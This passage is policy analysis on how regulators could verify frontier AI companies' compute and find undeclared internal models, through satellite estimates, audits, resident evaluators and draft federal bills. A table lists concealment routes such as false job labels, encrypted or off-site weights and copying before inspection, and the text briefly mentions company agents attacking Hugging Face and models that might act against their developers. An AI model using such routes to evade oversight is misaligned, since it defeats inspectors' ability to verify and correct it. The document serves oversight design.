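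OpenAI also chose what to measure, testing the models on a fixed sample of its own code. In an interview about GPT-4.5, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff explained that the company's code is not on the internet, so a model can't have memorised it. But for the same reason, outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits the sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

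OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If a new method splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by 11% even if the model predicts the text equally well. A regulator could avoid most of these problems by choosing its own secret text, having every company run its models on it, and measuring the loss per character.

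Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. The two companies used different text, so their figures can't be compared directly.

### From loss to capability

To estimate a model's capability from its loss, an outsider has to assume that a given fall in loss always produces the same gain in ability and that later stages of training add about the same amount to every model, but neither assumption has held up well.

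OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written for Anthropic by its chief science officer, also objects to using pretraining loss as a measure of capability, because the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

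Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies, a regulator who tracked only pretraining loss would miss about half of their progress, though Ivanov doubts that anyone can assume this.

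In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss started falling much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index has a matching change in trend, according to Techkoll. On December 5, three METR researchers suggested, as a possible explanation only, that models also differ in how well they use a longer written answer, and that progress in this skill can raise test scores while the loss barely moves. Someone who relied on the loss alone would have badly underestimated OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025, and may have overestimated it in 2026.

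### From satellite images to training compute

Outsiders can estimate a company's computing power without figures from the company. Epoch AI does this for 96 data centres and explains how in its *Methodology*.

Analysts first find a site through news reports, permits or satellite images. Rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Local permits often give the number and capacity of the generators. The analysts then count the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so this gives the power available to the computers. They estimate the number of chips by dividing that power by the amount each chip needs.

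Take the data centre that Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, part of the Stargate project. Epoch AI put the power of its computing equipment at 824 megawatts in late November 2026. Suppose the chips are Nvidia B200s, which use up to 1,200 watts each. Epoch AI multiplies the chip's power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the equipment:

824,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 395,000 chips

Each B200 is about as fast as 2.5 of Nvidia's older H100s, so the site has the computing power of about a million H100s (Epoch AI's figure is 1.019 million). Assuming 40% utilisation, the earlier formula for training compute gives the most computation the site could do in 90 days.

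| Step | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Power per building, including cooling | 147 megawatts | 139 to 190 |
| Power for computing equipment, whole site | 824 megawatts | 780 to 1,070 |
| Computing power, in H100s | 1.02 million | 0.96 to 1.32 million |
| Training compute in 90 days, using every chip | 3.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations | 2.2 to 5.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Training compute in 90 days, using a quarter of the chips | 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

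The range in the first row comes from six sources that Epoch AI compared, including reports of the site's power and Epoch AI's own cooling and chip models. The next two rows scale that range up, and the last two also allow for utilisation between 30% and 50%. Few sites have six sources. For a typical site, Epoch AI thinks its power estimate has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, which would mean 590 to 1,150 megawatts for a site of this size.

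The largest uncertainty is how OpenAI uses the chips. A data centre training a model looks much like one answering customers' questions when seen from above, and rental agreements between AI companies and data-centre owners are often secret. If OpenAI uses a quarter of the chips for training instead of all of them, the estimate of training compute changes by a factor of four, far more than the error in the power estimate.

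The method also misses many sites. Epoch AI estimates that its data cover 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It is more likely to miss sites below 100 megawatts, and its cooling model does not work on the standard Amazon data centre, which has no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of chips. At Abilene's efficiency, a company would need only about 26 megawatts of computing equipment to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, enough to reach California's threshold. A company could therefore train a model that the law covers in a data centre that satellite analysts have never noticed, even though they are good at finding the largest ones.

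A regulator could use Epoch AI's data, which it publishes free. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells access to a similar model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that even Epoch AI does not explain in detail how to interpret satellite images, so officials would need some training to check its work.

### Chip sales, spending and filings

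Chip sales figures can help find computing power that satellite analysts miss. If a manufacturer sold a million chips and analysts can place only half of them, the other half are at locations the analysts haven't identified. Epoch AI compares the sites it tracks with chip sales to calculate how much of the total it has covered. It also uses data on which companies own which chips to guess which ones are in a building, assuming that owners install chips about three months after buying them.

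Outsiders can also estimate a company's computing capacity from its spending. In Epoch AI's cost model, servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that rate, a company that reports spending $10 billion on AI servers has bought about 385 megawatts of equipment, equivalent to roughly 480,000 H100s. The estimate is rough because large buyers negotiate their own prices.

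Estimates of computing growth based on spending and on satellite images roughly agree. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) multiplied the yearly growth in spending on training (about 2.6 times) by the improvement in computing per dollar (about 1.35 times), and concluded that training compute was growing about 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3 times a year. A company that reported much slower growth than its competitors would need to explain the difference.

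Share-offering documents are useful because a company can be sued for misleading investors in them. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) quotes a filing from early November in which Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. In August, the company had told the public that AI had "not yet" doubled its research speed. The filing was more alarming, although lawyers write such warnings broadly so that investors can't complain later.

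Cotra then estimated how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it had doubled the company's overall rate of progress. Part of that progress comes from adding chips, so progress from better methods would have to more than double, perhaps speeding up two to three times. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips matter equally, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in methods, or about four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find. The estimate is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but it depends heavily on the assumption about chips. If labour counted for 70% of the result instead of half, a gain of two to three times in methods would need only 2.7 to 4.8 times the labour.

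Hiring is a weaker signal. A sudden increase in job advertisements for a new research team may show what a company plans to work on, but a company whose models do more of the research might hire fewer people.

Leaks can be much more specific than any of these signals, but outsiders rarely get enough detail to confirm them.

### Why released models can mislead

The simplest way to estimate what a company has in-house is to extend the trend in its released models by the usual delay before release. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. Scores on Anthropic's internal capability index have recently risen about 29 points a year, so a six-week delay corresponds to a lead of about 3.3 points, and a six-month delay to about 14.5. This method doesn't work for a model the company never releases, because it has no release delay.

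A company can also hide its progress by releasing less. Suppose its best internal model improves by 7 points every quarter, and it releases the first model of the year but withholds the next three. Outsiders would see no progress for nine months, while the company's best model would have improved by 21 points.

Internal scores suggest that the gap between internal and public models has sometimes been small. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) compared two of Anthropic's internal models with public models that have the same dates in METR's November assessment. The internal models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress. But dprkay thinks each pair are versions of the same pretrained model, so the comparison can't be used to estimate the capabilities of an internal model with no public counterpart.

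METR's public and internal data suggest different rates of acceleration. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models for METR, using an index that has no break in early 2026. Two weeks earlier, METR had estimated from internal data that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025.

Anthropic's internal index and Epoch AI's index can both be right, because they cover different companies and use different tests. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and long independent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end. The choice of tests matters even among public models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures when companies introduced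 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, but not on a fourth. The fourth measure gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

Public data revealed part of Anthropic's acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that Anthropic's models started improving about twice as fast in late 2025 even on the ordinary ECI. OpenAI's models had a similar change in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. The post suggests that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. METR's internal evidence helped with the narrower question of whether progress continued at the faster pace after Mythos Preview.

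Even a steady trend gives an uncertain estimate for a single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's time horizons to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling rate changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons doubled every four months, a model six months ahead of the public ones would have a horizon 2.8 times as long, so the error in the public models' horizons could be nearly as large as the lead an outsider was trying to estimate.

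### Which estimates turned out to be right

Epoch AI has compared a few of its physical estimates with better evidence. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI's analysts counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, its cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. But the analysts had adjusted the model using those same cases, so it may be less accurate on new ones.

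Epoch AI at first calculated 1.5 gigawatts of power for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because its analysts mistook the cooling equipment for a more powerful type. They noticed the error because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. An error of 30% would have been much harder to spot.

Forecasts of data centre construction have been fairly accurate. In November 2025, Epoch AI (2025) predicted that several would soon need a gigawatt each. A year later, the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, and two other sites were close to or above a gigawatt including cooling. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach a gigawatt first, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Epoch AI appears to have been right, but the figures confirming its forecast also come from Epoch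 AI.

Outsiders have had mixed success in judging research progress. OpenAI's loss record confirmed earlier outside reports that its pretraining had stalled, but anyone who expected the stall to continue in 2026 was wrong. Mowshowitz recalls that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that was too low, though METR also said 1.3 would not be surprising.

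Most of these confirmations concern buildings and released models. No outsider has published a precise estimate of an unreleased model's ability that a later disclosure clearly confirmed. The two bloggers who predicted Mythos Preview's time horizon came closest to a proper test, but METR's measurement was not enough to show which prediction was more accurate.

### What a regulator could do with them

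Outside estimates are most useful for checking a company's reports. Suppose a company with sole use of the Abilene site tells a regulator that it did 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training there last quarter. The site could have done four to ten times as much. The company may have used the remaining chip time to serve customers, which would be normal, but the regulator can ask for customer usage records that account for it. If the company instead reported 10<sup>28</sup> operations, more than the site could have done, the regulator should ask where the other chips are.

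A difference of 20% or 30% between an outside estimate and a developer's claim would mean nothing, because the estimates are not that precise. A regulator that treated every mismatch as suspicious would waste its few inspectors' time.

An upper limit on a developer's compute is also a poor guide to the most its models can do, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that it may fall tenfold or more a year, though such estimates are very uncertain. In September the start-up Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, for about $500,000. It then spent about $4 million on a larger run and beat every public open-weight base model on tests of perplexity. By its figures, the larger run took roughly 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>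 operations, which is well below the European threshold and too little for satellite analysts to notice.

Regulators can use outside estimates to identify which companies could have trained a very large model and to spot when a company's figures are inconsistent. These estimates don't show whether a particular model can plan a cyberattack or help make a biological weapon. Even an official with OpenAI's complete loss record could not have distinguished GPT-4o from o3 without testing them.

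## Proposals for compulsory audits and resident evaluators

To find out whether a company has a stronger model than it admits, inspectors need a legal right to look inside the company. So far, outsiders have mostly needed the company's consent. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). Several proposals from 2026 would make outside audits compulsory, and some would station evaluators permanently in companies' offices.

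### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. It proposes that auditors examine the whole company, because a model can do harm without leaving the company. Auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Depending on the level of assurance, they might interview staff and examine model internals, training processes, records of decisions and how chips are divided among projects.

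The levels range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that can withstand deception.

| Level | Access | What an auditor can conclude | Resistance to deception | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company provides | Mainly facts about one system | Low | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information | Risks across the company | Less reliance on the company's statements | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
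| AAL-3 | All relevant systems and processes | Risks across the company, with more confidence | The auditor takes fewer assumptions on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | As AAL-3, with stronger checks | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | High | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 audit could support the claim that a particular model scored below a threshold on specific tests. An AAL-2 audit would suit claims about how a company uses AI in its research. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic had features of both levels, because it examined company-wide records and interviewed staff but could not use the unreleased models.

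Verifying a company's claim that it has no stronger model requires an AAL-4 audit, because a company that hides a model is deceiving its auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 for leading companies now. An AAL-2 auditor might find a hidden model by luck, but finding nothing would prove little. The regulator's hardest question, whether a stronger model exists, would therefore remain open.

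They also want audit findings to lapse automatically once a key assumption behind them no longer holds. They propose occasional in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, with extra reviews after major changes and automated monitoring in between.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the work well, but their employers could also gain from a law that required more evaluations.

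### What an audit costs and who should pay

Goyal and colleagues measured the resources an audit requires. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internal calculation the auditor could access, how many questions it could ask, and how large it was. They then looked for combinations that gave equally good results. If an auditor with less access can do as well by asking more questions, a company and an auditor can trade access for questions.

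Whether an auditor can make up for limited access to a model by asking more questions or using a larger auditing network depends on the task. In a test for bias, extra questions and a larger network mattered more than access. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive in another test, where the auditor had to notice when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. To detect lies by four large language models, the auditor needed to see one internal layer, and seeing more added little.

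The second test is closest to a regulator's problem because it involves a developer who cheats. The result suggests that a company can't make up for refusing access by letting inspectors ask more questions. But Goyal and colleagues ran that test on 1,500 small classifiers, which are very different from leading models. They also did not study tests of dangerous abilities, where running the model for days can be expensive.

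Staff time is easier to estimate. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's work. If ten companies each had two assessments of that size a year, the work would occupy about 12 people full-time. Compulsory audits would cover more subjects and might take five times as long, in which case they would occupy only about 60 people in total. The money is available, but people who understand these models and have no ties to the companies are scarce.

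An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for easy terms, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of listed American companies, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One simple option would be for a regulator to collect a fee from each company and assign its auditor.

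### Three designs for a federal law

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill has three sponsors from each party, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16 and Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a third proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describing the proposal as an early outline. Lifland (2026) quotes most of the proposal's principles in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

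| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | An annual auditor and, for the largest companies, a licensed verifier | Evaluators who register but need no licence | Government testers, licensed outside testers or both, plus resident evaluators |
| Who pays | The developer, which also chooses | The developer may pay | Not settled in the quoted principles |
| Access | Records, systems and staff, with limits on copying | No right of entry reported | Roughly what an employee has, for resident evaluators |
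| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | No duty to publish audits reported | Serious incidents; Amodei has also backed publication of evaluators' key findings |
| Refusing an auditor | Up to $1 million a day, and a court order | No penalty reported | No penalty in the quoted principles |
| Stopping a model | The commerce secretary can order it | The Commerce Department must persuade a court | The government can block it through a defined process |

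The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the three with enough detail to judge closely. A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A company with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. The verifier's work would explicitly cover models that the company uses only internally, and the verifier would have to report at least every six months.

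The verifier sends each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company can't read bad findings and then withdraw, as companies could in METR's pilot. Officials can obtain the unredacted report and the evidence behind it, and can order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier finding. But they can't enter the company's premises or subpoena its records under this bill.

The annual auditor has a weaker position than the verifier. A company can make the auditor read documents on company premises and forbid it to take notes or copies. Restrictions on the verifier, however, must be narrow, and its report must describe any that mattered.

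A company that refused access for 90 days could owe $90 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a violation in California. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development or internal use, with fines of up to $10 million a day and prison for people who wilfully disobey. Unless it says otherwise, a suspension order also covers later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, which would make it harder to evade the order through distillation. To suspend a model, the secretary needs at least a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Refusing to admit auditors is not itself a ground for suspension, and it may prevent the secretary from getting the evidence needed for that finding.

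The bill has other weaknesses. Like the state laws, it exempts start-ups with no revenue from its main duties and doesn't require companies to list their models. A licensed verifier could lose its licence for bad work, but victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for wilful misconduct. The bill would also judge a model by whether its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is an awkward standard because two honest verifiers could agree on every fact about the model and still reach different answers.

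The first verification report could also take about two years to arrive. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, the company would have another year after the first licence is issued to hire a verifier, and the verifier would have six months to report. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill's limits on state laws are aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes, so the annual audits Illinois has planned from 2028 would probably never start.

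Anthropic's draft bill is considerably weaker. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Stanciuc that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. That is a serious risk when the customer wants to pass. Evaluators would at least have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, and the developer could not tie their pay to the result. The only part Anthropic has promised to rewrite is the one that overrides state laws.

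As written, Amodei's November plan is much stronger. Evaluators would work inside each company, assess whether its safety practices are adequate and check that they operate as described. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". That view is hard to reconcile with the draft his company had been circulating weeks earlier.

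The plan would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait. Lifland supports the idea but estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Someone would have to verify that the company waited. A resident evaluator could read the new model's usage logs, but a researcher could still ask the model for an idea during a safety test and use it the next day.

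Neither the bill nor the plan will become law soon, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects a better chance of passage once Democrats control both chambers, although the White House may resist. A state could act first. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations every four months.

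### The fight over publication

In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. But both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to competitors. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, while OpenAI defended its right to cut confidential information.

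Two of the precautions under discussion would weaken the checks. One would have company employees watch the evaluators work. An engineer who knows about an undeclared model is unlikely to mention it with a colleague listening, especially after OpenAI's October dismissals. The other would bar an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. This would protect secrets but make it harder to notice when one company's records lack something that every other company's records include.

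The FRONTIER Act would handle disputes over secrets better than a private contract can. The company could redact the public report, but it would have to describe and justify each redaction, and officials could have a redaction reviewed within 30 days. The public would still have to trust the officials, but they would at least have seen the whole report.

### Searching a company for an undeclared model

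An inspector looking for a hidden model would do best to start with what any model needs: chips for training, storage for its weights, and people or programs that use it. Each of these leaves records, usually with different teams.

| What to inspect | Whom to interview | What could give the model away | How a company might hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments for chips, cloud services, buildings and power | Finance staff | A cluster missing from the company's declaration | An affiliate pays |
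| Logs of the program that assigns jobs to chips | The engineers who run it | A large job that belongs to no declared model | A false label |
| Storage systems and backups | Storage administrators | Weight files that match no declared hash | Encryption, or an outside account |
| Usage logs for internal models | The team that runs internal tools | Requests to an unfamiliar model | A separate system for a few people |
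| Test results and release decisions | Safety testers, executives | Scores for an unknown code name | The company never tests it |
| Lists of who may open which files | Security staff | A small group with its own large store of data | Shared accounts |

Where inspectors should look depends on the model's size. Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy 100,000 H100s for about a month. Dozens of people would notice that much chip time going to an unknown project, and the developer would struggle to explain the job logs. Distilling a small model from a larger one might take 1,000 chip-hours, too few to stand out among ordinary experiments. But the small model's weights would still fill about 64 gigabytes of storage, and staff would have to send it requests. For small models, inspectors should spend more time on storage and usage logs than on chips.

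Inspectors also need to reach the evidence quickly. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about two terabytes, which a company could copy to another site in under three minutes over a fast connection. Deleting the original would leave traces in storage logs and backups, but a company with a week's warning could remove many of them. An inspector who arrives without notice, or who already works in the building, is much more likely to find the weights or traces of their deletion.

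Inspectors also need to keep a record from each visit. If they can't copy a job log in April, they can't tell in October whether the company has rewritten it. The FRONTIER Act would cause this problem because it lets companies forbid annual auditors from copying anything. A sensible compromise would let auditors keep a hash of each log.

The bill's auditors probably could not carry out such a search. They can demand what is "reasonably necessary" for their work of assessing safety frameworks and risks. A company could argue that this doesn't require searching every storage system for unknown files. Congress could settle the point by requiring a complete list of models and telling auditors to verify it. Otherwise, officials might have to rely on the Defense Production Act, if it is still in force.

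Resident evaluators would hear new code names in meetings and notice when a team moved to a locked floor. They would also face METR's problems with independence, probably in a stronger form. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few evaluators with deep access and many with more independence but less access. A regulator could use both, by having residents watch continuously and a team from a different organisation visit twice a year to check their work.

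### Making companies release models first

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes making Amodei's waiting period a period of public use. A company could not use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. There would then be market evidence about the models that matter most.

Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow without such a rule. Releasing a model takes work on safeguards, products and legal questions, which slows the company's research. Each release may also provoke a public reaction that secret research does not.

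One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel answers that if a company doesn't trust its monitoring enough to let the public use a model, it certainly shouldn't let that model build the next one. This is convincing for a model that might act against its developer, but less so for an obedient model that is very good at hacking. A few thousand identifiable employees can use such a model fairly safely, but if it is released to millions of strangers, some of them will keep trying until they get past its safeguards.

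Patel also accepts that public versions might refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use them for it. The public then couldn't measure the ability that makes the internal version worth regulating. Outside testers would still need access to the version without refusals, as they do now.

The rule also would not reveal whether a company had broken it. Checking that staff were not secretly using a newer model would require the same job logs, storage records and interviews as any other search. The proposal would greatly improve the evidence about declared models, but it would lead to some misuse and would not replace inspection.

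### Subpoenas, regulatory capture and resilience

Kelsey Piper, the journalist who exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, has called for a congressional subpoena. Congress already has the power to issue one, which is a great advantage over any bill. From January, Democratic committee chairs could demand a list of internal models, containment tests and board papers, and question executives under oath, without the president's signature. Committees that have so far written letters to OpenAI would no longer have to rely on what it chose to answer.

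An employee's tip could help a congressional committee decide what to demand, but committees have few people who can tell a thorough test from a weak one, and they can't run a model themselves. A company can also resist a subpoena. Criminal contempt cases depend on the Justice Department, and civil cases can take so long that the model is no longer of interest by the time they end. A subpoena could establish what a company knew on a certain date, but a regulator also needs to know what the company is building now.

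David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to the whole approach. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company shapes the rules to suit itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also reports an unenthusiastic response to Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

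The leaked draft partly supports this charge. In it, Anthropic wrote rules for its own industry that would let developers pay unlicensed evaluators and would make its models hard to block. Fixed costs are also a larger burden for small companies. But ten resident evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, about 0.15% of the AI spending at which the FRONTIER Act's verification duty begins, and smaller companies would not have to hire them. A waiting period would hurt the leading companies most. If capture is the danger, it makes sense to stop developers from choosing their own auditors, but leaving developers unaudited would hardly reduce their influence.

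In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on society's ability to withstand harm. They call societal resilience, alongside institutional reform, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience helps even when models are secret. A hospital that has repaired its software and kept good backups is safer from an AI attack whether or not the attacker's model has been disclosed. Resilience also helps against models from foreign companies that American inspectors cannot visit.

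Defenders have limited money and need to know which threats are coming and when. Project Glasswing's partners could repair flaws early because Anthropic had told them what Claude Mythos Preview could do. If Anthropic and OpenAI had not disclosed the cryptographic weaknesses they found in December, the organisations that most needed to hurry would not have known that they needed to.
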